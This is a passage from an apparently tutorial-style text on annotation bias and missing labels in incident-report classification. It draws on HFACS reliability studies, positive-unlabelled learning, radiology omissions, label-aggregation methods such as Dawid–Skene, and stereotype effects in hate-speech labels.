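In practice, reports from different offices usually differ in wording. Suppose the eastern pilots call a single flight a "sector" and the western pilots call it a "leg". A classifier can match all 120 labels by relying on this word, and training will push it to do so. It will then have learned to recognise the office, but it will still score very well on further reports from the same two offices.

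Suppose the airline then opens a third office, where pilots also write "leg". The classifier will label every report of a tired crew there as a planning problem. A safety manager who counts the reports in each category will see tired pilots in the east and bad rosters in the west. She may send the eastern pilots on a course about sleep and leave their rosters unchanged. A simple check is to replace "leg" with "sector" in some reports and see whether the classifier's labels change.

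Hospitals may have the same problem. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (Alfred, 2024) cites earlier research showing that the category of a patient safety report depends partly on the filer's profession. Nurses and pharmacists probably describe events in different words, so a classifier could learn to recognise the profession in the same way.

### Categories that depend on what someone was thinking

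HFACS separates skill-based errors from decision errors by how much conscious thought the act involved. A pilot who forgets a routine step has made a skill-based error, while one who considers the weather and decides to fly into it has made a decision error. An analyst can usually tell from the report what the pilot did, but often has to guess what the pilot was thinking. In Ergai's study, decision error had the lowest agreement of all 19 categories, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 (interpreted in the same way as kappa). Skill-based error scored 0.56.

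The professionals also disagreed about a driver who underestimated the weight of a container and tipped his forklift over. Of the 125, 73% called this a perceptual error, 20% a decision error and 7% a skill-based error. Ergai accepts that someone could argue for either of the two most common answers. The driver may have misjudged the weight by eye or made a poor plan.

In cases like these, annotators must rely mostly on the wording. One of the survey's statements begins "The captain chose to continue fishing despite the severe weather predictions". The verb "chose" strongly suggests a decision. If the statement had said that he "kept fishing", an annotator would have had to guess whether he had weighed the forecast or ignored it. A classifier trained on such labels will learn to associate "chose" and "decided" with decision errors. If one investigator uses those verbs often and another avoids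 them, the classifier will find more decision errors in the first investigator's reports, regardless of what the people involved were thinking.

### Levels of detail and the catch-all category

Annotators can agree about an event and still label it at different levels of detail. Suppose a taxonomy lists "human factors", "fatigue" and "sleep loss", each narrower than the last. Of ten analysts who read similar reports, four choose "human factors", three "fatigue" and three "sleep loss". If the classifier treats the labels as mutually exclusive, it will learn scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and choose "human factors", the vaguest label, although six analysts thought that tiredness was involved. A developer can avoid this by also counting each narrow label towards the broader ones, which gives "fatigue" a score of 0.6.

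Finer categories are also harder to apply. In Ergai's survey, alpha was 0.79 for coders' agreement on the tier and 0.67 for their agreement on the category. *A Test of a Systems Theory-Based Incident Coding Taxonomy for Risk Managers* found a similar problem with a taxonomy for accidents in organised outdoor activities. Risk managers could use it to code causes throughout the system, but had trouble finding the right codes at the second and third levels of detail.

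A catch-all category such as "other" creates a different pattern. Alfred cites an earlier finding that 25% of patient safety reports carry vague labels such as "miscellaneous" or "other", which staff then have to reclassify by hand. Reporters do not always have the category descriptions available when they file. Some of the vaguely labeled reports presumably describe events that fit no other category. Others may describe ordinary falls or medication errors, filed by someone who was busy or unsure.

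A classifier trained on these labels treats "other" as a kind of event and learns whatever the reports filed under it have in common, perhaps that they are short or come from a particular ward. Each fall filed under "other" also becomes a training example of an event that is not a fall.

The data set for Alfred's own classifier contained 861 reports from a hospital's maternity units, sorted into 25 event types. The classifier trained on only the seven most common types, which covered 627 reports. This gave it more examples per type, but it will mislabel any report of the other 18 types because it can only choose among those seven.

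On 126 test reports, the classifier matched the label on file 75% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, ranged from 0.96 for laboratory tests to 0.40 for omissions or errors in assessment, diagnosis and monitoring. It tended to label the latter as care coordination or communication. The two categories plausibly overlap, since a midwife who notices a worrying reading and tells nobody has arguably failed at both. In 12 of the 31 mismatches, the classifier ranked the label on file second. Some of its first choices in those reports may also have described the event correctly, even though the hospital had recorded a different category.

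### Definitions that change

HFACS exists in several versions. The mining version has a fifth tier for outside influences, such as pressure from environmental groups. The US Department of Defense added detailed subcodes, called nanocodes, beneath the main categories. If a developer pools mining and airline reports, outside pressure will have its own category in the mining reports, but airline analysts will have had to file it under another category or leave it out. The classifier can then match the analysts' labels more closely by detecting which industry a report comes from, much as it did with the two offices.

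The same can happen within one organisation over time. Suppose the invented airline files tired crews under "adverse mental state" until 2025, when it adds a "fatigue" category. A classifier trained on ten years of reports may keep using the old category because it has seen more examples of it. It may also learn to choose between the two categories using details that date a report, such as the name of a new aircraft type. The airline's chart of fatigue incidents will rise sharply in 2025 only because the codebook changed.

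Content moderators face a similar risk when they combine data sets. If one data set counts any insult to an ethnic group as hate speech and another counts only calls for violence, the same insult is labelled hate speech in the first but not in the second. A classifier trained on both can fit these conflicting labels by using slang to identify which website each comment came from.

Jonk (2023) calls variability between raters a common problem in aviation occurrence reports and suggests that automatic labelling could make the labels more uniform. It probably would, since a single classifier applies the same rule to every report. But if the classifier was trained on labels from several offices or several editions of a codebook, that rule may depend on the office or the year.

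### How consistently people apply HFACS

Olsen (2011), in *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, notes that HFACS seems to have had more reliability studies than most similar systems. The results of these studies vary widely. Ergai summarises the earlier ones, including a large study by Wiegmann and Shappell, who developed HFACS, and one by Li and Harris of accidents in Taiwan's air force. The table gives either the percentage of factors on which coders agreed, or kappa or alpha.

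| Study | Coders | Material | Same tier | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegmann and Shappell | 5 raters | Over 6,000 factors from 2,500 general aviation accidents | – | Kappa 0.72 |
| Li and Harris | An instructor pilot and an aviation psychologist | Factors from 523 air force accidents | – | 72–96%; kappa 0.44–0.83 |
| Olsen, controllers | 4 air traffic controllers | Findings from 14 incident reports | 64.8% | 36.1% |
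| Olsen, specialists | 3 human factors specialists | The same findings | 56.4% | 34.5% |
| Ergai | 125 safety professionals | 95 single statements | 84.8%; alpha 0.79 | 68.7%; alpha 0.67 |

Ergai's coders chose the same category almost twice as often as Olsen's. According to Ergai, the researcher in both studies had already picked out the causal factors in each report, so the coders only had to classify them. Having coders find the factors themselves does lower agreement, but it therefore cannot explain this gap.

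Training is a more likely explanation. Olsen's coders taught themselves from a workbook, whereas Ergai's took a two-day course and did the survey immediately afterward. The material also differed. Olsen's coders read whole incident reports from military air traffic control, while Ergai's read isolated statements. Ten graduate students had tested those statements in two rounds so that the most troublesome could be rewritten. That removed some of the ambiguity that analysts face in their ordinary work.

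The mix of categories probably also raised agreement in Ergai's study. Ergai used five statements for each of the 19 categories, so an easy category such as physical environment (alpha 0.82) counted as much as a hard one. In real accidents in aviation, rail and mining, skill-based errors are usually the most common unsafe acts, often followed by decision errors. Both are among the five categories on which Ergai's coders agreed least, so a realistic mix might well have produced lower overall agreement. But Ergai's and Olsen's studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed, and Olsen had only seven coders.

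Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), who published the survey under the dissertation's title, describe HFACS as reliable. That is generous at the category level, because nine of the 19 categories had alpha values below 0.67, and the dissertation treats even values from 0.67 to 0.79 as supporting only tentative conclusions. Shappell and Wiegmann co-wrote the paper, and a company called HFACS Inc. provided the training.

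Two weeks after first classifying the survey's 95 statements, 59 of the coders classified them again. On average, they repeated their own earlier choice 78% of the time, compared with 69% agreement between different coders. So roughly 10 of the 31 percentage points of disagreement between coders reflect stable differences in how they read the categories. The rest comes from inconsistency in each coder's own choices, and training can average out much of it. The estimate is rough because more than half the coders did not take part again, and those who did worked at home or in their offices.

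### The dispute over finer codes

*Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable agreement. Agreement was higher when coders had more training and when users had made fewer changes to the framework.

Burnham (2017), who worked at the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that eight of the 14 papers had not specifically examined reliability. He also argued that the review misrepresented three studies of the Defense Department's version. Overall agreement in those studies was acceptable, but largely because coders agreed on which nanocodes plainly did not apply. Two coders who each tick three of 147 nanocodes, with none in common, still agree on the other 141, or 96% of the list. Burnham added that the Air Force stopped coding two classes of ground mishap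 in October 2015 because the system was unreliable.

Shappell replied that nanocodes were added by users and are not part of HFACS, and that discarding the framework was imprudent when the Defense Department could have cut the number of nanocodes. His defence is reasonable for the 19 categories, but it doesn't help a developer whose training labels are nanocodes or who needs that level of detail to tell fatigue from boredom.

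### People and a classifier on the same reports

In *Comparing Human and Machine Learning Classification of Human Factors in Incident Reports*, Boesser and Jentsch (2021) trained a classifier on labels like these, using 17,253 reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The classifier could give a report several labels. They also asked six people to label 400 reports each. Agreement among the six was comparatively low, and the classifier tended to do well on the labels they agreed about and badly on those they disputed.

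The encouraging interpretation is that some constructs are easier to recognise. If a crew misheard a clearance, the report will probably describe the misunderstanding, so a person or a program can find it. Complacency leaves fewer traces in a report, which makes it harder for either to identify.

However, keywords would produce the same pattern. Analysts who follow the mention rule agree with one another and are easy for a classifier to copy, whether or not they are right about fatigue. Classifiers can rely on words that have little to do with the event. Alfred examined which words had influenced the hospital classifier and found that "our" and "or" were among the words that led it to file one report under equipment.

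Part of the pattern may also come from the scoring. Developers measure performance against human labels, so if 15% of those labels are random slips, even a perfect classifier will appear to be right only 85% of the time. A classifier will therefore score lower on disputed labels even if it has learned them well.

To separate the first two explanations, one could collect reports in which either the keyword or the event appears without the other. Some would say that a crew had barely slept but use no word for tiredness, and others would mention fatigue only to rule it out. If annotators and the classifier still did well on these reports, the construct would really be easier to recognise, but if both did badly, they had been relying on the keyword.

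### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct remedy for overlapping categories is to allow several labels per case. The eastern and western offices could then label a report about a tired crew as both adverse mental state and planned inappropriate operations, and learning which office a report came from would not help the classifier predict its labels. Agreement can still be low, as Boesser and Jentsch found when they used multiple labels. Annotators have to consider every category for every report, and those who stop at the first one that fits will leave out others that apply.

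If each case must have a single label, the codebook can include a rule for each pair of categories that people often confuse. The airline might file a tired crew under planned inappropriate operations if the roster left less than ten hours for rest, and under adverse mental state otherwise. Such a rule is easy to write and should raise agreement quickly, at least where analysts have the roster. But ten hours is an arbitrary threshold, and a badly chosen one would bias all the analysts' labels in the same way. The office would also have to relabel its old reports, or the classifier would learn from two different definitions.

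Merging the two categories removes the borderline between them. On one of Ergai's statements, 66% of coders chose decision error and 31% chose skill-based error, so almost all of them would have chosen a combined category. But the airline could then no longer tell lapses of habit from bad decisions, which may call for different remedies. Merging categories makes sense if nobody would act differently on them.

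A more thorough option is to redesign the taxonomy. According to a University of New South Wales summary of her doctoral research, Nikki Olsen compared more than 20 classification systems across six industries. Her recommendations include designing a system for one field, limiting its size and using fewer psychological terms. When she applied them to the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS, reliability rose by more than 20 per cent at every level.

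In an earlier study that Ergai describes, 11 air traffic control officers agreed on only 39.9% of that version's categories, so considerable disagreement could remain even after a gain of that size. A system built for one field also makes it harder to compare accidents across industries. Olsen's result need not contradict the finding by Cohen and colleagues that HFACS is more reliable when users leave it unchanged, because the Defense Department's changes added codes, whereas Olsen recommends having fewer.

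Finally, annotators can have an "unclear" option, so that they don't have to guess at things like a forklift driver's intentions. The option works best if they must also record what information is missing. Otherwise, annotators in a hurry may use it as a catch-all, like "miscellaneous". If developers drop the unclear cases from both training and testing, only the easier cases remain, and the classifier looks more accurate than it will be in use. Developers should at least publish the share of cases marked unclear, and if investigators later establish what happened in some of them, test the classifier on those as well.

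## What a model learns when labels are missing

When a form accepts several labels per report, the data are complete only if analysts enter every label that applies. An analyst who reads that a tired crew landed with a failed hydraulic pump may tag only the pump failure and move on. The data file then has a 0 in the fatigue column, as it would if she had considered fatigue and ruled it out.

### What an empty box can mean

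When an expert doesn't label a report with fatigue, she may have ruled it out, never thought about it, or noticed it but stopped after recording the main cause. Fatigue is easy to overlook with 19 categories and easier with 147 nanocodes. Standard training treats all three cases as "no" and lowers the model's fatigue score for similar reports.

Medical records have the same gap. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that records usually list the diseases doctors have diagnosed, rarely the ones a patient doesn't have, and that diabetes often goes undiagnosed. Radiologists mostly mention a finding when they see it or want to rule it out. *Symmetric Siamese Networks for Longitudinal Chest Radiograph Change Detection* follows the usual convention of counting a finding as absent if the report either denies it or doesn't mention it. For the main radiographic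 findings in that study, 82% to 100% of these absences were cases where the report didn't mention the finding.

Radiologists sometimes leave out a finding because an earlier report already described it. For *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist compared 40 chest X-rays with their reports and found visible conditions that the reports did not describe, including fluid around the lungs. The phrase "stable findings" covered many of them. A colleague with the earlier report would know which conditions the phrase referred to, but a model trained on the later report alone would not learn them.

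### The tagging rate

Suppose the analysts never tag fatigue when it played no part. A report then gets the tag only if fatigue contributed and the analyst recorded it:

P(tagged | x) = e(x) · P(true | x)

Here e(x) is the tagging rate, the chance that a true case with features x gets the tag. The formula is the earlier one for label errors, with the false-tag rate b set to 0 and the miss rate a written as 1 − e(x).

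In the invented data set, fatigue was a cause in 200 of the 1,000 reports. This calculation ignores the mention rule and assumes that the text makes fatigue's role clear in all 200 and that equipment also failed in 100 of them. The analysts tag fatigue in 90% of the 100 reports where it was the only cause and in 30% of the 100 where equipment also failed, for a total of 90 + 30 = 120 tags.

A well-trained model learns how often analysts tag fatigue in each kind of report, so it scores the fatigue-only reports 0.9 and the equipment-failure reports 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 100 fatigue-only cases, including the 10 that the analysts missed. It flags none of the 100 equipment-failure cases, although the analysts caught fatigue in 30 of them.

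A developer who compares the model's output with the analysts' tags will find that the two agree on 96% of reports. She will count 10 false alarms, all of which are real fatigue cases, and 30 misses, although the model actually missed 100 cases.

A threshold of 0.2 would catch every case in this example, but only because the text is always clear. When reports are less clear, no single threshold works, as with the mention rule. A report that describes an equipment failure and makes fatigue 90% likely scores 0.27. That is lower than the score of about 0.32 for a report that describes no failure and makes fatigue only 35% likely.

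A model can still rank cases correctly when annotators tag them unevenly. Bekker and Davis describe a situation where annotators tag a positive case less often the more it resembles a negative one, as when doctors miss a disease with few symptoms. If the tagging rate depends only on how clear the case is, clearer cases still score higher, and the developer only has to find the right threshold. The airline's problem is harder because a broken pump makes annotators less likely to tag fatigue, even when the fatigue is obvious.

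### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data, or PU learning. The tagged cases are positive examples, and all the others count as unlabelled instead of negative. Elkan and Noto (2008) describe facing this problem in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, while working on a database of proteins that help carry signals across cell membranes. Biologists had listed thousands of proteins that belonged in the database, but nobody keeps a list of proteins that don't.

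Elkan and Noto assume that every true case has the same chance c of getting a tag, whatever its features. Replacing e(x) with c and rearranging the formula gives:

P(true | x) = P(tagged | x) / c

A developer can train an ordinary model on the tags and divide its scores by c, the share of true cases that are tagged. She can skip the division if she only wants to rank cases. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the model's scores over tagged cases kept out of training. A tagged case is certainly a true one, so its score should equal c. In a simulation where 20% of the true cases had tags, they estimated c at 0.193 from only 20 tagged cases.

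The airline's tagging rate differs between the two kinds of fatigue case. The two kinds are equally common, so the average rate is 0.6. Dividing the scores of 0.9 and 0.3 by this average gives 1.5 and 0.5, when both probabilities should be 1.

Elkan and Noto's preferred estimate is the average score of the tagged cases. Here that is 0.75 rather than 0.6, because three-quarters of the tagged cases are fatigue-only reports. Elkan and Noto also consider using the model's highest score, which is 0.9 here.

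| Value used for c | Corrected score, fatigue the only cause | Corrected score, equipment also failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (true average) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 (average score of tagged cases) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 (highest score) | 1.0 | 0.33 |

A developer who sees a probability above 1 at least knows that something is wrong. The last row looks reasonable, yet the model misses every case with an equipment failure.

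Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, let the tagging rate vary from case to case. If analysts tag 30% of cases of some kind, each tagged case stands for 1/0.3, or about 3.33, true ones, so their method counts it as 3.33 positive examples and −2.33 negative ones. Together, the airline's 30 tagged equipment-failure cases contribute −70 negative examples, which cancel the 70 untagged cases wrongly marked negative in the training data.

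This works if the developer knows e(x), but she cannot determine it from the tags alone. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of report have a fatigue tag. The data would look the same whether fatigue contributed to all of the reported events and analysts tagged 30% of them, or it contributed to only 30% and analysts tagged every one of those.

A sound correction needs information from outside the file. The most direct kind is a set of cases with known answers, including untagged ones, large enough to measure the tagging rate for each kind of report. Without it, the developer has to make assumptions about how the analysts tag reports. Bekker and colleagues show that knowing which features affect tagging helps. If only equipment failure affects it, the airline can split its reports into those with and without a failure and estimate a constant tagging rate for each group.

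Even then, it needs another assumption, such as that each group contains some reports in which fatigue is certain. The highest score in the group then equals the tagging rate. But if the clearest equipment-failure report makes fatigue only 50% likely, the highest score will be 0.15 instead of 0.3. The airline will estimate the tagging rate at half its real value and double every probability in that group. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, which proposes a different assumption, criticizes existing methods for either needing case-by-case tagging rates or assuming too much about how people tag.

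### Findings that radiologists left out

In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists re-examine chest X-rays for findings that the original reports did not mention. The X-rays came from CheXpert, a large collection of images and reports.

| Finding | Cases found on review | Not mentioned in the report | Share of unmentioned findings that were present |
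|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 142 | 16 (11.3%) | 19.8% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 55 | 21 (38.2%) | 9.9% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 32 | 14 (43.8%) | 7.2% |

When a report didn't mention an enlarged heart, the heart was normal about 93% of the time. Even so, the convention of treating an unmentioned finding as absent labels 44% of the enlarged hearts as normal. One reason radiologists leave them out is that intensive-care doctors often order an X-ray to check the position of a tube or other device, and the radiologist answers that question.

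The percentages are based on small counts and may be somewhat high. Kobayashi and colleagues counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable, so some "omissions" may be disagreements about a faint shadow.

The researchers then trained models that write reports. They showed each model pairs of reports that differed in whether they mentioned a given finding, and trained it to prefer the right one. Ordinary training teaches the model to leave out findings that the radiologist left out. When the researchers randomly deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the true mentions, models trained this way missed more and more real findings. With 30% deleted, models trained with a PU correction still detected 76–77% of real findings. The test favoured the correction, because the deletions were random and the researchers gave the method the true share of positive cases.

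On 500 X-rays that five other radiologists had assessed, the correction helped the models recover findings that the original reports had left out, though the sample was too small to be sure of consistent gains. It didn't help with enlarged hearts, the finding with the highest omission rate. A statistical test indicated that the enlarged hearts radiologists had mentioned differed systematically from those they had left out, so the assumption of a constant tagging rate failed for this finding.

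### When only the most obvious label survives

An annotator who stops after labeling the main cause leaves one label per case, and that label isn't chosen at random. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with complete object labels. They deleted all but one label per photo and trained models on what was left. The scores below are mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks photos that contain an object above photos that don't, averaged over all kinds of object.

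| Label kept for each photo | Ordinary training | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 79.2 | – |
| Object an image-and-text model matched best | 62.7 | 70.8 |
| Object a classifier was most confident about | 56.3 | 69.8 |
| Largest object | 46.1 | 58.4 |

Each of the last three rows has exactly one label per photo, but under ordinary training they differ by almost 17 points. So it matters a great deal which labels are missing, as well as how many. Dividing an object's scores by a constant would not fix the problem, because that leaves the ranking unchanged.

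Jin and colleagues found that handbags that kept their label tended to look different from those that lost it. A model trained on prominent handbags is less likely to recognise one that is half hidden under a table. *One Coin Has Two Sides*, which introduced this version of the problem, proves that it is harder than the version in which labels are lost at random.

Jin and colleagues designed the best method in the table. It looks for objects that probably lost their label and gives them partial credit during training, which recovers between a third and three-fifths of the loss. But for every method, the researchers kept complete labels on a fifth of the training photos and used them to choose the final version of each model. The airline would not have those complete labels.

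### Why rare categories suffer most

Suppose hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, contributed to 5 of the airline's 1,000 reports. If analysts tag each cause 60% of the time it applies, the model gets 120 tagged examples of fatigue, which is plenty to learn from, but only three of hypoxia. The real tagging rate for hypoxia is probably lower, since analysts are less likely to think of a cause they almost never see.

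The threshold makes this worse. A headache is weaker evidence of a rare condition than of a common one, so reports rarely make hypoxia nearly certain. If a report makes it 70% likely, a 60% tagging rate lowers the score to 0.42, which is below the threshold, and the model doesn't flag it. Correcting the score is also nearly impossible, because there are too few cases to estimate the tagging rate. If a full investigation found that analysts had tagged three of the five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

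Wang, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Saliency Regularization for Self-Training with Partial Annotations* that most categories are absent from most images, so negative examples already far outnumber positive ones, and missing labels widen the gap.

Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on 260 hospital incident reports of each type in *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*. In a random sample of 6,000 reports from one teaching hospital, only 14 were about a deteriorating patient. At that rate, a developer would need more than 110,000 reports to find 260 examples, and about 370,000 if staff tagged only 30% of the deterioration cases. Each report in the study had just one type, so a deterioration filed as a medication error would not count towards the 260.

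### Asking for a yes or no

The airline could instead require an explicit answer for every category. A "no" would then mean the analyst had at least seen the question, and a blank would mean nobody had answered it.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, did this for chest X-ray reports, after finding that existing labels did not clearly separate "negative" from "unmentioned". Three radiologists each read 100 reports and rated 13 conditions on a five-point scale from confidently absent to confidently present, making 3,900 judgements in all. They resolved disagreements by majority vote and discussed the conflicts that remained. Because they were interpreting the reports and not the X-rays, their answers can establish what a report implies about an enlarged heart, but cannot reveal an enlarged heart that the report's author never mentioned. Similarly, an analyst who explicitly marks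 "no" for fatigue cannot recover fatigue that the pilot left out of the report.

Explicit answers also make testing easier to interpret. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) examines AI models that check sentences in a report against a list of findings. When the list omitted a finding, some checkers rejected nearly every correct statement that the finding was absent, while others accepted nearly every one. A newly trained model's apparent improvement therefore depended partly on the checker.

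The main drawback is the time it takes. With 19 categories, 1,000 reports require 19,000 answers, or about 26 hours of work at five seconds per answer. With 147 nanocodes, the same reports take about 204 hours. Analysts facing a form that long may click "no" all the way down, and the developer would then mistake those clicks for considered answers.

An option that takes less work is to have software pick five of the 19 categories at random for each report and require a yes or no only for those. Analysts then give 5,000 answers, about 260 per category. When training on a report, developers can leave out the categories that weren't asked about instead of entering a 0 for them. The gaps are then random and don't depend on what an analyst found worth recording. *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi Label Classifiers From Single Label Annotations* (2023) cites earlier evidence that a larger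 set of partly labelled images can sometimes train a better model than a smaller, fully labelled one. But 260 answers about hypoxia would include only one or two cases, so the airline would do better to ask about its rarest categories on every report.

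## Combining several experts' labels into one

When three analysts label every report, the airline ends up with three columns of fatigue labels, but ordinary training needs one. Most teams merge the columns before training by taking a vote, letting a senior expert decide, or estimating statistically how far to trust each annotator.

### Majority vote

Majority vote works well against random error. If three hurried analysts each enter the wrong tag on a random 15% of reports, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same report. The majority will be wrong on about 61 of 1,000 reports, compared with 150 for a single analyst.

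This works because the analysts make their mistakes on different reports. Suppose instead that two of the three follow the mention rule, while the third finds out how each crew had slept and judges every case correctly.

| Kind of report | Reports | First two analysts | Third analyst | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, mentioned | 120 | Fatigue | Fatigue | Fatigue |
| Fatigue, not mentioned | 80 | No | Fatigue | No |
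| No fatigue, tiredness mentioned | 40 | Fatigue | No | Fatigue |
| No fatigue, not mentioned | 760 | No | No | No |

The majority vote follows the mention rule in every row and gets 120 labels wrong, the same number as it would without the third analyst.

### Adjudication by a senior expert

Many projects have two people label each case and ask a senior expert to settle the disagreements. If the airline pairs an analyst who follows the mention rule with the analyst who labels every report correctly, they will disagree on 120 reports. A senior expert who judges those correctly will correct all the errors while reading only 12% of the reports. But if both analysts follow the mention rule, they will never disagree, so the senior expert will have no reports to review and all 120 errors will remain.

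The senior expert may also share the bias, and perhaps taught the office the mention rule. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical diagnosis, warn that the tempting assumption that a senior clinician is always right biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. In the airline's records, the correct analyst would appear to be wrong 12% of the time, while the analyst who follows the rule would never appear to be wrong.

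One advantage of adjudication over a vote is that people can give reasons. The third analyst can point out that a crew had been up since three in the morning, and she may persuade colleagues who outnumber her. Munir and colleagues cite research in conflict zones where disagreement about hate speech reached 71% and local experts had to discuss the context to resolve it.

### The Dawid–Skene method

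A vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. To weight them properly, one needs to know how often each is wrong, which seems to require the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way round this for patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. Their method alternates between two estimates:

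1. Estimate the true label of each case, at first by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those estimates, and work out how often the annotator misses a true case and how often he or she tags a false one.
3. Estimate the true labels again, using these error rates as weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For step 3, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a formula that, for three analysts, amounts to:

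P(true = k | labels) ∝ P(true = k) · r₁ · r₂ · r₃

Here k is a possible answer, and each r is how often, when the true answer is k, that analyst gives the label they gave in this case. We compute the product for "fatigue" and for "no fatigue", then scale the two results to add up to 1.

Suppose fatigue contributes to 20% of incidents. A careful analyst tags 95% of fatigue cases and 2% of the others, while two careless analysts each tag 60% of fatigue cases and 30% of the others. Both careless analysts tag a report and the careful one does not. Multiplying the base rate by the probability of each analyst's decision gives 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.0036 for fatigue and 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.0706 for no fatigue. The probability of fatigue is about 5%, although the majority voted for it.

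The multiplication is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of the model. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states another assumption, that an annotator's answer depends on the case only through its true label. The mention rule violates both, because the answers of annotators who follow it depend on a word in the text, and these annotators make errors on the same reports.

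### How the method fails on the 1,000 reports

If the airline starts the method from the majority vote, the first estimate of the true labels matches the mention rule. Measured against that estimate, the two analysts who follow the rule are right 100% of the time and the correct analyst is right 88% of the time. She appears to miss a quarter of the fatigue cases and to wrongly tag almost 10% of the other reports. Because the other two appear to make no mistakes, their labels decide every report in the next round, so the estimate stays the same and the procedure stops.

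Starting from more accurate error rates doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the airline starts from the true error rates but allows a 1% chance that the third analyst is wrong on any report. The first pass then labels all 1,000 reports correctly. The second pass changes the label to "fatigue" on the 40 reports where a rested crew mentioned being tired. The third pass removes the "fatigue" label from the 80 fatigue cases where the crew didn't mention being tired, so the labels again follow the mention rule.

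The assumption of independence causes this. Two analysts who made the mention rule's errors independently would disagree on about 172 of the 1,000 reports. These two disagree on none, so the model fits the labels best by treating both as always right. Torrance (1994) found the same distortion in statistical methods of this family used to evaluate medical tests. The methods underestimate the error rates of observers whose errors are correlated and overestimate those of any independent observer in the group.

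An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each case is. It still assumes that analysts' errors are independent after accounting for skill and difficulty, so it would rate two analysts who always agree as highly skilled.

Known answers can help, depending on how one uses them. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models and used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates. In the airline's case, the method started with good estimates but moved away from them, so the airline would do better to measure the analysts' error rates on reports with known answers, keep those rates fixed and run step 3 once. This is the same as the first pass above, which got everything right.

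Without outside evidence, such as known answers for some reports, no method of combining labels can detect a bias that most annotators share. Suppose that at a second airline the mention rule is correct on every report and the third analyst is the one with odd habits. Its three columns of labels could be identical to the first airline's. A method that uses only the labels would then produce the same answers for both airlines, and those answers would be wrong for at least one of them. An assumption such as "the analyst who telephones crews is more reliable" can help decide which labels to trust, but it comes from knowing how she works, not from her labels.

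### Stereotypes in hate-speech labels

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) looked for shared bias in real labels. The study traced stereotypes from individual annotations to merged labels and then to trained classifiers, using a theory from social psychology that people judge groups mainly by warmth and competence.

In the first part, 857 American adults rated the warmth and competence of eight groups, including women, immigrants and Muslims. They then labelled 56 posts about those groups from the social network Gab, all of which earlier annotators had disagreed about. Participants applied 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point of competence they gave it on an eight-point scale, which compounds to about 23% from one end of the scale to the other. Their odds of disagreeing with other participants were also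 roughly 25% lower for each extra point. Warmth had no clear effect.

The second part used the merged labels for the whole collection of 27,665 posts, each labelled by at least three of 18 trained annotators. Because the researchers had no stereotype ratings from these annotators, they measured how closely each group's name is associated with words for competence and warmth in English Wikipedia. Among the 5,535 posts that named a group, annotators disagreed more about groups with low scores on either quality. The majority was also more likely to label a post hateful if it named a group stereotyped as less competent.

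That last result is the opposite of the first part's finding, that groups seen as less competent received fewer hate labels. Davani, Atari and colleagues offer two explanations. The 18 annotators, mostly young, educated and liberal, may have been especially alert to attacks on marginalised groups. Or people on Gab may attack those groups more often, in which case the labels could be right.

For the third part, the researchers trained each of three kinds of classifier 100 times on the merged labels, using a new random 80% of the posts each time. On the remaining posts, all three kinds more often mistook harmless posts for hate speech if the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The classifiers built on the language model BERT flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual" but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". The hate speech that the three kinds missed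 showed no consistent pattern.

Two of the three kinds of classifier were language models already trained on a great deal of other text, and they could have picked up stereotypes from it. The third used only word counts from the labelled posts and still showed the pattern, though its link with competence was weaker. So at least some of the effect probably came from the posts and their labels.

A "false alarm" here means a departure from the majority label, so a classifier that perfectly copied a biased majority would have none. The third part therefore shows that classifiers exaggerated an association in the data, but the second part cannot establish whether that association was bias. The first part is the most direct evidence that stereotypes influence labels. Showing that the 18 annotators made the same errors would require a judgement of the same posts from another source.

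### A separate output for each annotator

Some researchers avoid merging the labels before training. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that voting can produce inconsistent labels even when each annotator is consistent. If two posts contain the same insult but go to different annotators, one may be labeled hate speech and the other not.

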